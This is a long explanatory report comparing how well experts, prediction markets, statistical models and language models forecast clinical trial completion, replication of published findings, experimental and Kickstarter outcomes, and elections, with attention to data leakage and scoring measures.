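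Some of that accuracy came from the registry itself. Once a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. The typical completed trial reached 102% of its target and the typical stopped trial 47%. Ranking the trials by this percentage alone gave an AUC of 0.755, higher than the 0.716 of a machine-learning model that used every field in the record. The model's AUC fell to 0.556 once Fezzi removed enrolment. CT Open's simple methods used enrolment too. If their figures were also final ones, the same leak may have helped them, although CT Open tests predictions of results instead of completion.

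The language models lost little without the enrolment figure, because they could identify many of the trials. Fezzi removed each trial's title and registration number and asked the models whether they recognised it. Claude returned the exact eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. A model could not guess that number from a description of the patients and drugs. The models' own claims of recognition were uninformative, because they claimed to recognise between 89% and 99% of the trials. When Fezzi gave them only the title and number, they forecast about as well as they did with the full design.

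Researchers often test whether a model is remembering outcomes rather than predicting them by checking whether it does equally well on trials with recently posted results. Fezzi shows that this check can fail. Results typically reach the registry a year after a trial finishes, and every trial in the test set had finished before Claude's training ended. Claude named 66% of the trials in the newest group, almost the same share as overall, so its steady accuracy across the groups isn't evidence that it can predict results.

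A fairer test used 136 other cancer trials whose status became final after November 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ended. Fezzi gave the models each trial's record as it stood before the status changed.

| Forecaster | AUC on the 675 older trials, enrolment removed | AUC on the 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
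| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |
| Machine-learning model | 0.556 | 0.566 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 were still better than chance, but the intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek include 0.5. The fall could have happened because the models could no longer recall outcomes from training or because the trials were harder. Fezzi separated these causes by using the models' different training dates. Claude's training ran until June 2026, so its training data could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials, but GPT-5.5's could not have. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on those 93 trials, but it was 0.01 there and 0.24 on the 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have trained on. Memory therefore does not seem to explain the lead, though the size of the lead is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early.

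A model could rank trials well and still give poor probabilities. DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the older trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the historical completion rate. Claude scored 0.101 on the same full records, where memory and the enrolment leak both helped. Fezzi used Claude to write analysis code and draft the paper, which is a possible concern because a Claude model came first. Fezzi also released every reply so that others can check the numbers.

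Predicting whether a trial will be completed is also different from predicting whether it will succeed. Of the stopped trials in Fezzi's wider collection, only 16% had stopped because the treatment seemed not to work, while 28% had trouble recruiting patients. The closest human comparison is probably the investigators' predictions of whether their own trials would recruit fully, which had an AUC of 0.64. Claude's AUC of 0.72 is higher, but the trials, the years and the exact question were all different.

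### The contest still to be held

None of these studies had medical experts and current language models forecast the same unfinished trials. Their scores are also hard to compare. The studies of experts report Brier scores, but Fezzi knew of no earlier study of machine prediction of trials that reported them, and CT Open ranks its entrants by accuracy and similar measures. A company that wants a probability for a single drug cannot tell from accuracy alone whether outcomes the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

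CT Open's schedule would suit a proper contest between experts and models, because each three-month window may yield 250 to 300 trials with no earlier results. An AUC near 0.7 has a typical error of about 0.03 when measured on 300 trials, compared with about 0.11 on 25. Recruiting enough experts also looks feasible. Doussau and colleagues collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 specialists, about 49 for each of their 25 trials. The same number of forecasts spread over 300 trials would give about four per trial, and the models could answer the same questions on the same day.

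## Who predicts better whether a published finding will replicate?

People and machines have also competed to forecast whether published findings will replicate, that is, hold up when researchers test them again with new data. The largest comparison comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. In its main results, published in April 2026, the human forecasters were right about three-quarters of the time, while three machine systems could not reliably tell which claims would replicate. Newer systems did better in a public contest that ended in August 2026, and the best of them may now be about as good as the human groups.

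### Why the feedback is costly

Replicating a finding requires a new sample, which may mean recruiting hundreds of volunteers or finding a second set of official statistics. Reproducing it means rerunning the original analysis, which requires only the original data and code.

Most people who rely on a study can't wait for a replication. An official who wants to copy a successful school programme has to judge from the paper whether the result is real, and usually never learns whether that judgment was right. Even SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, ran replications for only 164 of the 3,900 papers in its sample, or about 4%.

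Whether a replication counts as successful can also depend on the measure used. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026), the SCORE team applied 13 measures of success to its replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest measure required the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. The most lenient pooled the old and new evidence, which favours success because every original result was positive. SCORE's headline figures use the most common measure, which counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

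López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested measures of replication success on studies of the sizes typical in SCORE. One original study and one replication often gave too little information for a definite conclusion. Some of the outcomes used to score forecasters are therefore probably wrong. If one in ten were wrong, a forecaster who knew the truth about every claim would still be scored as right only 90% of the time.

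### Earlier forecasts

Before SCORE, researchers ran prediction markets and surveys alongside four large replication projects. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pools the resulting forecasts of 103 findings. Market prices and average survey answers both correlated above 0.5 with the outcomes, and the markets did somewhat better.

According to the Replication Index blog post *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a simple rule did nearly as well as the markets on the same 103 findings, though it was still often wrong. The rule predicts success whenever the original study's p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, is below 0.005. Pawel and Held (2020) built a fuller statistical forecast from the original effect and its margin of error. Their formula shrank the effect, because published effects tend to be too large, and allowed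 for real differences between the original study and the replication.

Other researchers trained models on past replications. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) describes models that used features such as the sample size, the effect size and whether the claim involved one variable or an interaction between two. In a test registered in advance, the models correctly predicted 71% of later replications, with an AUC of 0.73 (0.5 is guessing), which was about as accurate as the markets. The test covered only 21 experiments, so luck alone would typically move the result by about 10 points either way. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the wording of papers and also reported accuracy close to that of markets.

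Specialists can be badly wrong about work in their own field. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers to forecast replications of preclinical experiments (laboratory and animal studies that come before trials in people). On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect. Five replications had reported results by then, and all failed.

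If each study's chance of success had been 75%, and the five were independent, all of them would fail about one time in a thousand. Five studies are therefore enough to show that the researchers were too optimistic. They can't show whether the researchers could tell stronger claims from weaker ones, because there were no successes to compare with the failures.

### How SCORE chose its claims

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, coordinated the sampling and the replications. According to its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the 3,900 papers appeared in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields including criminology, economics, marketing and sociology.

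The team drew papers and claims at random and made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication. Researchers started work on 198 of these and finished 164. They tested several claims from some papers, for a total of 274. Whether a replication went ahead depended on money, materials and who was available, not on chance. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of the replicated ones, while political science made up 14% of the sampled papers and 9% of the replicated ones.

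Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated. The replication rate was 49.3% when each paper counted once. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Because the base rate is so close to half, a forecaster can't score well just by knowing it. Giving every claim a 55% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every claim a 50% chance.

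### Two ways of asking people

SCORE paid for two separate human efforts. Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne led repliCATS, in which participants judged a claim, discussed it with their group and then judged it again. The groups assessed 4,000 claims. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, lists 38 formulas for combining the participants' answers into one forecast.

Charles Twardy at the company Amentum led Replication Markets, which covered 3,000 papers. Participants earned rewards for accurate survey answers and traded contracts tied to replication outcomes.

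*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checks both methods against 37 replications. The table gives each method's median result and the range around it.

| Method | AUC | Share of outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 73% (68% to 76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) | 68% (59% to 78%) |

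The success rates in the Center for Open Science's announcement, 76% and 78%, are each method's best result, equal to 28 and 29 correct answers on 37 replications. The repliCATS median was 68%, or 25 correct. With 38 formulas to choose from, one was likely to do well by luck, so the medians are a fairer guide to how the methods would do on new claims.

The sample is also too small to show which method is better. A forecaster who is right 73% of the time in the long run would typically score about 7 points above or below that on 37 claims. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, a much larger set than Mody and colleagues describe. If the newspaper's figures are correct, the typical error falls to about 4 points.

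Experience seems to matter less than one might expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes a similar exercise on 100 claims from early pandemic research, in which beginners and more experienced groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

### How the machine systems worked

Three teams built automated systems for SCORE. Sarah Rajtmajer's team at Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which small trading programs took the place of people. The team's later description of the method gives the steps:

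- Software turns each paper into 41 numbers, covering its statistics, authors, journal, funding and text.
- Each trading program starts from one past study and buys either "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts, depending on how that study turned out.
- A program trades only if the new paper is similar enough to the kind it specialises in.
- Each purchase moves the price, and the final price is the forecast.

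During training, the programs that made money stayed in the market and produced slightly altered copies of themselves. Like the "human forest" for clinical trials, the method forecasts a new case from similar old ones.

The University of Southern California's system, MACROSCORE, used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network of linked items. The technology company TwoSix built A+, which broke a paper's text into structured statements and traced the structure of the argument.

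Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems matched the spread of the human forecasts modestly well but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that failed to.

### Why earlier successes did not carry over

In an interview in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* (Brown, 2026), Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, was asked why the machines did so badly. He began by saying "we don't know", then added that the systems used the leading methods of 2019, before large language models were in general use.

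The systems' training target was probably part of the problem. SCORE had thousands of human forecasts but few replication outcomes, so the teams designed their systems to predict what the experts would say. A system that imitates imperfect forecasters usually predicts outcomes less accurately than they do. For example, suppose the experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, and the machine's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts'. If the machine has no information about the outcomes beyond what it learned from the experts' forecasts, its correlation with the outcomes will be about 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5).

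*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.23 between replication outcomes and the various human and machine forecasts in SCORE, with a range from −0.10 to 0.47.

The SCORE papers also differed from those in earlier tests. The model built by Altmejd and colleagues was trained on laboratory experiments, for which sample size and the type of effect are good clues to whether a finding will replicate. Many SCORE papers analysed existing data, such as surveys or economic statistics, for which sample size is a much weaker guide to whether a result is sound. Past replications also came mostly from psychology and economics, which supplied 351 of the 402 outcomes that Rajtmajer's group used to train a later version of its market. Eight came from sociology and six from political science.

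Earlier tests may also have overstated how well models predict replication. With only 21 experiments in a test, an average model can easily score well by chance. An early version of the Penn State market forecast only some of its test papers. It was very accurate on those, but that is weak evidence of how it would have done on the papers it skipped.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to the public in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). It used outcomes from SCORE that it had not yet published, so no language model could have had access to them. Teams received training data from hundreds of past replications, plus the text of each new claim, its effect size and its p-value where available. They could use any automated method and had to give each claim a probability of replicating. Each team could submit up to three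 sets of forecasts in the first round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2025 | Early 2026 | August 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best entry scored below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | 4 points above bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
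| Replication rate, bottom fifth of forecasts | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 50% each time. Some teams used language models, and Nosek said these did terribly too. According to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the median AUC was 0.53, close to guessing.

The teams' forecasts were much better in the second round. The median AUC rose to 0.66, and the median share of correct answers rose from 51% to 63%. Calibration also improved. Claims with higher forecasts now replicated more often, though those with the highest forecasts still replicated less often than predicted. One likely cause of the improvement is that teams could now train on the 132 outcomes from the first round, which came from the same programme as the new claims. Seven teams were also new, and the published analysis does not separate the two effects.

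The best second-round systems were "in line with or ahead of" earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison set. Nosek said in April that the machines were getting close to the human assessments. The typical system had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.76 for people. That gap is uncertain because the human figure comes from only 37 replications and has a typical error of about 0.08. An exact comparison would need human and machine forecasts of the same claims, scored the same way, with each side's method chosen beforehand.

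Scores fell in the third round, when seven of the 15 teams did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The new claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, so the teams had no outcomes from it to learn from. The systems still ranked claims that were more likely to replicate above those that were less likely, though with a smaller gap than before. The Center for Open Science thinks weaker calibration may have contributed more to the drop in scores, because teams may have expected a replication rate like those of earlier rounds. Claims with the highest forecasts replicated far less often than predicted.

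That expectation explains only part of the decline. A team that gave every claim 55% would have scored 0.256, compared with about 0.249 for a team that gave every claim 46%. That difference of less than 0.01 is enough to push a weak system past 0.25, but not enough to give a good system a bad score. The drop to 46% also doesn't prove that health findings are harder to replicate. If the true rate were 55%, the rate in a sample of 41 claims would typically differ from it by about 8 points, so 46% would not be unusual.

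Before the third round, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. A system is not yet consistent if its scores depend on where the claims come from. Forecasts are often most needed in new areas, where researchers haven't run enough replications to know the base rate.

### People and trading programs in one market

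Rajtmajer's group also tested whether people and machines would do better together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets from April 2023 in which 97 researchers traded alongside the programs. The markets covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, and each ran for 12 hours. Participants received the papers two days early. Each participant had $25 to invest in each market and kept the final balance from one, which the organisers picked at random. Each program had $500.

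For comparison, the programs also traded alone on all 30 claims. People traded without programs on only 15, in economics, sociology and psychology.

Chakravorti and colleagues' hybrid markets did worse than people alone in psychology and worse than programs alone in marketing and education. These results don't support their conclusion that the hybrid consistently matched or beat both. They compare the markets by mean absolute error, the average gap between the final price and the outcome. In psychology, the error was 0.378 for people alone and 0.523 for the hybrid. In economics, the hybrid's error was 0.411 and people's was 0.414, a negligible difference on five claims.

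Mean absolute error is also a poor measure for probabilities, because it rewards exaggeration. Of the 30 claims, 17 replicated, so giving every claim a 100% chance would have produced an error of 0.433, lower than the hybrid's overall 0.454 and the programs' 0.470. The table below uses the Brier score, which does not have this fault, to assess the final prices for the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered.

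| Market | Correct calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People only, prices as published | 9 of 15 | 0.244 |
| People only, one price corrected | 10 of 15 | 0.208 |
| People and programs | 7 of 15 | 0.258 |
| Programs only | 8 of 15 | 0.262 |

The correction concerns one sociology claim, for which the paper gives a human price of 0.23 but records the prediction as "will replicate". Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, used language models to help spot the conflict. The price was probably 0.77, which is 0.23 short of 1, the value for a successful replication. With that price, the hybrid's large lead over people in sociology almost disappears.

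People alone therefore did best on either version, though 15 claims are too few to be sure. Across all 30 claims, the hybrid scored 0.246 and the programs 0.249, so neither did much better than always forecasting 50%.

The programs gave the hybrid market little useful information. As the PREreview comments also note, they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76. They seem to have learned that most findings in their training data replicated, but not how to spot the exceptions. Their trades pulled the hybrid market's prices towards that range. People trading without the programs put four of the claims that failed to replicate below 0.50, but the hybrid market put all four above it, including a psychology claim that people priced at 0.17 and the hybrid at 0.57.

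## Can models foresee the results of new experiments and ventures better than experts?

SCORE's machine systems failed to predict which published findings would replicate, but language models have done well when asked to predict results directly. They beat neuroscientists at telling real findings from altered ones, and the best of them ranked business ventures more accurately than managers and investors. They only tied with people on social science experiments, and their lead in judging AI research ideas is based on only 45 questions. No model in these contests clearly beat a large group of specialists who had a financial stake in being accurate.

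### What the forecasters had to predict

The largest study covers survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 of these experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 measured effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a cross-section of Americans would answer in each group, and took the difference between the simulated groups as the model's forecast. The study also includes 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once.

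Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 paper abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote an altered version of each abstract, with the same background and methods but a different result, such as "increases" in place of "decreases". Experts then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. For the models, the researchers counted the version to which the model assigned a higher probability as its choice.

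*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models and people can pick which of two AI research ideas scored higher on the same benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for searching older papers. Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 pairs, with five people on each topic.

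*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared human and model forecasts for 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. Nineteen models predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more. Separately, 346 managers judged three pairs each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three people with business-school training and experience in fields such as venture capital ranked all 30 projects. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

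In the newest of these studies, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026), language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the score after each change, but the study had no human forecasters.

| Task | Models | People |
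|---|---|---|
| Effects in survey experiments | GPT-4 about level with people | Combined forecasts |
| Real or altered neuroscience abstract | 81.4% correct (average of 15 models) | 63.4% (171 neuroscientists) |
| Better of two AI research ideas | 64.4% | 48.9% (majority of five); 60.0% (best researcher on each topic) |
| Order of 30 Kickstarter projects by money raised | Rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.74 | 0.04, 0.36 and 0.45 (investors); 0.19 (managers) |
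| Effect of a change to a machine-learning program | Direction right 69% to 82% of the time | None |

### Could the models have known the answers?

Leakage was impossible in the Kickstarter tournament. Csaszar and colleagues chose projects that had launched after the models' training ended, collected every forecast between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and posted the forecasts publicly before the results were known. Leakage also seems unlikely to explain the social science result, because GPT-4's forecasts remained strongly correlated with the real effects in studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff.

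Every pair of AI research ideas included at least one that appeared after GPT-4.1's cutoff, and the search tool returned only older papers. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 projects that had never been public, where it picked the better idea 63.6% of the time.

Luo and colleagues checked whether models had memorised BrainBench by comparing how predictable a passage was to the model with how well ordinary software could compress it. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorisation and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But for models whose training text is known, scientific articles from that text scored much like articles outside it, so the check would probably miss a paper that a model had seen once. Luo and colleagues interpret this overlap as a sign that models store articles as general patterns. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024)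 gives stronger evidence against memorisation. In it, a small model trained only on neuroscience papers, excluding the BrainBench items and all preprints, still matched the experts.

A subtler problem is that scientists write abstracts after they know the results, and may choose the background to fit those results. The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the rest of the abstract. They may have been reasoning from the methods, as Luo and colleagues believe, or picking up hints written in hindsight. Testing the models on descriptions written before the experiment, such as registered research plans, would distinguish these explanations. People saw the same hints, so the hints can explain the gap between people and models only if the models used them better.

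### How strong was the human competition?

The Kickstarter contest was the fairest. Everyone worked from the same summaries, the investors could earn an extra $400 for being the most accurate, and the managers could win bonuses of up to $100. The investors worked on camera and from paper, without a search engine or AI. However, the headline gap between 0.74 and 0.45 compares the best of 19 models with the best of three investors, and Csaszar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.063 for it. Seven of the models did no better than the top investor. The lead over the managers was much clearer (p = 0.001).

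The summaries also suited the models. GPT-5 had written them from the project pages, in about 500 words each, leaving out the names, pictures and reward prices. Csaszar and colleagues chose this format partly because some models handle images badly. Real backers see the whole page, and a venture investor would normally meet the founders.

The results also depended on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the top investor (the paper's introduction gives about 60%, which doesn't match its results). But a backer would care most about finding the few big successes, since one project raised $481,926 and the average was about $44,000. The managers' five favourites raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, about level with the leading models, while the top investor's five raised 50% as much as those projects.

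The researchers repeated the test on 26 more projects without human forecasters. The models' correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, so their lead is unlikely to be pure luck.

The neuroscientists had less reason to try hard, since Luo and colleagues report no payment for taking part. They averaged 10 years' experience, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, but students gave about 40% of the answers, and many people judged work outside their speciality. Specialisation made little difference, however. Accuracy was 66.2% among the fifth of answers where people rated their expertise highest.

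BrainBench also scored each person separately, although about five people judged each abstract. If five people are each right 63.4% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 74% of the time. That would cut the models' lead from 18 points to about 7. But real experts' mistakes probably overlap, so a vote would help them less.

In the contest on AI ideas, the researchers earned a flat $50 however well they did. Of these researchers, 68% had published on their assigned topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each answer. Their majority vote got only 22 of 45 pairs right, against 29 for the system. Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but the gap was 15.5 percentage points with a typical error of about 10, because there were so few pairs. The system also led the best researcher on each topic by only two pairs, though Wen and colleagues picked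 those researchers after seeing the scores, which inflates those researchers' results. The system had learned from 6,000 solved examples, and the researchers had no equivalent.

In the social science contests, GPT-4 competed against combined forecasts, which are harder to beat than a single expert's. It did about as well as the pooled human forecasts on the survey experiments and the pooled expert forecasts on the megastudies. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, also found a tie. In a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, the combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

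### Getting the size right

The contests on abstracts, research ideas and Kickstarter projects tested only whether forecasters could pick the right or better option. A correlation does not test whether the predicted sizes are accurate either. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1 even though each prediction is twice the actual shift.

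Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, estimates that GPT-4 typically predicts effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its forecasts would therefore help a researcher choose between messages but could lead them to plan a study with too few participants. A sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect would have only about a 29% chance of detecting one half that size. Halving the forecasts would correct the problem, but only for experiments similar to those in which it was found.

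Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the score, so they could check the size of each effect as well as its direction. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its forecasts accounted for about half the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Half the changes came from models told to make the score worse, so the direction may have been easier to guess than in real research, where every proposal is meant to help.

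The study concludes that all the models underestimate the size of changes. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But any forecaster who can foresee only part of an outcome should make forecasts less extreme than the outcomes. Someone deciding which changes to try needs to know how much real gain to expect from a predicted gain. The study's figures imply that each extra unit of gain that Opus 5.5 predicted corresponded to about 0.8 units of real gain (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). For the other four models, it was between 0.6 and 0.7. By this measure, the models exaggerated too, though less than GPT-4 did.

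### Why models do well on these tasks

The best-tested explanation is that each new case in these tasks resembles many old ones, so a model can learn patterns from past results. Before Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on past pairs, it picked the better idea about 52% of the time, even with the search tool. After training, it was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs. The untrained score was still better than chance, because the model had to pick the better idea with the pair shown in both orders, and random guessing would do that only 25% of the time.

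The system could have learned a shortcut, such as favouring the newer idea because papers usually report that their own method won. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing its performance on pairs in which the newer idea won and pairs in which it lost. It did about equally well on both.

Results in social science are similar. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. The training improved the match with human answers by 36% on entirely new studies, and by 71% when it included other conditions from the same study. In neuroscience, extra training on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from journal articles added only 3 points to a model's score on BrainBench, perhaps because its earlier training already covered much of the field.

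Models may predict results in a way that has little in common with a scientist's reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models perform equally well on scientific text whether it runs forwards or backwards.

Reasoning seems to help models predict the results of machine-learning experiments. When Bansal and colleagues raised Opus 5.5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest, the share of variation it explained rose from 35% to 49%, though the two weakest models gained almost nothing. Csaszar and colleagues also credit reasoning, because models with higher scores on a test of expert-level problems did better at forecasting Kickstarter outcomes. This evidence is weaker because it is a correlation across 19 models, several of them closely related.

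Models may also have an advantage because they judge similar cases more consistently than people do. But inconsistency probably explains only part of the managers' poor result, because each project's rank was based on about 70 judgments, enough to average out much of the random variation.

Two other features of the contests may favour models, but none of the studies tested their effect. Every case was a short written description, and models learned almost everything they know from text. Each case also posed a single, ready-made question, so forecasters did not have to find the relevant facts or decide what to ask. An experiment could give some investors the full Kickstarter page and others only the summary, then measure how much of the models' lead remained.

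### Why this skill may not reveal which claims replicate

A model can predict what a field usually reports without being able to tell which reports are true. BrainBench counts the published result as correct, whether or not it is true. Suppose half of a field's findings are flukes. A model that has learned the patterns in the field's results will choose the published result over the altered one for sound findings and flukes alike, and be marked right each time. Replication forecasters have to tell the sound findings from the flukes, even though both kinds of paper may read equally well. A direct test would have one model predict each finding's original result from the methods, then predict whether a replication would agree.

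A shortage of examples with known outcomes may also matter. Wen and colleagues had 6,000 past pairs to learn from, about 15 times as many as the replication outcomes Rajtmajer's group used. Teams scored better in the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge, when they had more outcomes to train on, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

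## Can anyone tell which election forecaster is best?

Replication outcomes are scarce because each one costs money. Presidential election results are free and arrive on a known date, but they are also scarce, with only one winner every four years. Statistical models, prediction markets, expert panels and superforecasters have all forecast recent US elections, and none has a long enough record to show that it is the best. In the November 2026 midterms, the leading models and markets scored so closely that their order depended on which races were counted and who did the scoring.

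### How a polling model works

FiftyPlusOne, a polling website run by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris, has published a detailed account of its model for the 2026 midterms. The model first averages the polls of each race, giving recent ones more weight. A poll loses about 3% of its weight a day early in the campaign and 14% a day in the last two weeks, when a week-old poll keeps about a third of its weight. Polls that a campaign or partisan group paid for tend to overstate that side's support by about 2 points, so the model corrects for this and halves their weight.

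The model then corrects for each pollster's usual lean, called a house effect. It measures how far a firm's polls are from the average in the races the firm covers. A lean measured from a few polls may be due to chance, so the model removes only a fraction of it, *n*/(*n* + 5) for a firm with *n* polls. If a firm's results are 3 points more Democratic than average, the model subtracts 1.5 points after five polls and 2.7 points after fifty. This correction cannot reveal a lean that all pollsters share, because it compares them only with each other.

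Besides polls, forecasters use "fundamentals", facts they know before anyone conducts a poll. Academic models of presidential elections use economic growth and the incumbent's performance. FiftyPlusOne's congressional model leaves out the economy and uses the state or district's past presidential votes, incumbency, the candidates' experience, their fundraising and any incumbent's earlier results. It also converts experts' ratings of each race, such as "Lean Republican", into expected margins. By Election Day, a typical House forecast gives about half the weight to polls, 40% to fundamentals and 10% to ratings.

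The last step is to estimate how wrong the forecast could be. Polls tend to miss in the same direction in many places at once, as in 2016 and 2020, when they understated Republican support almost everywhere. Suppose a party has a 70% chance in each of five seats. It will lose all five about once in 400 elections if the races are independent, but 30% of the time if one shared error decides them all.

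To allow for this, the software simulates the election 40,000 times. Each simulation adds a random error for the whole country and separate ones for each chamber, region, group of similar districts and individual race. A party's chance of winning the House is the share of simulations in which it wins at least 218 seats.

### Markets, experts and combined forecasts

A prediction market's price reflects whatever traders know or believe, including the models' forecasts, with no set formula for combining the evidence. The price estimates a candidate's chance of winning, while a poll estimates their share of the vote. Tufts Now (2026) gives the example of Maine's Senate race, where a poll had the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46% while Polymarket gave Democrats a 68% chance of winning. A three-point lead makes a candidate the favourite, but it is small enough for a polling error to account for it.

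Traders have money at stake, so they have a reason to be accurate. But a thinly traded market is noisy and easier to manipulate, and its bettors may simply follow the news, according to *How good are election prediction markets?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Even a busy market may depend on a few people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 1% of wallets controlled 68% of trading volume in markets on the 2026 congressional races.

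Some modellers now feed market prices into their forecasts. FiftyPlusOne does not, because traders already use the models, so the forecasts and the prices would partly reflect each other.

The best-known expert panels, such as the Cook Political Report, sort races into categories from safe Democratic to safe Republican. Their raters talk to campaigns and see private polls that are unavailable to models, but they change their ratings slowly. FiftyPlusOne found that in seats rated toss-ups 180 days before a midterm, the party out of power finished about 5 points ahead on average.

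PollyVote, a project by Andreas Graefe and colleagues, averages the forecasts within each method, such as polls, markets, expert judgment and statistical models, and then averages across the methods with equal weights. *Combining Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) tested this on the six presidential elections from 1992 to 2012. The combination was more accurate on average than any of its components, and combining reduced errors by 16% to 59% compared with the typical individual forecast. Six elections is a small sample, but PollyVote forecasts vote shares, so each election shows how far off it was, which is more informative than whether it picked the winner.

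### The record up to 2024

*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares forecasts based on fundamentals with those based on polls. The table shows the absolute error of each, in percentage points, in predicting the winning or losing party's share of the two-party vote.

| Election | Average of the fundamentals forecasts | Individual poll-based forecasts |
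|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.07 | 0.20 and 0.30 |
| 2012 | 1.32 | 0.70 and 0.90 |
| 2016 | 0.59 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 0.35, 1.75 and 2.10 |

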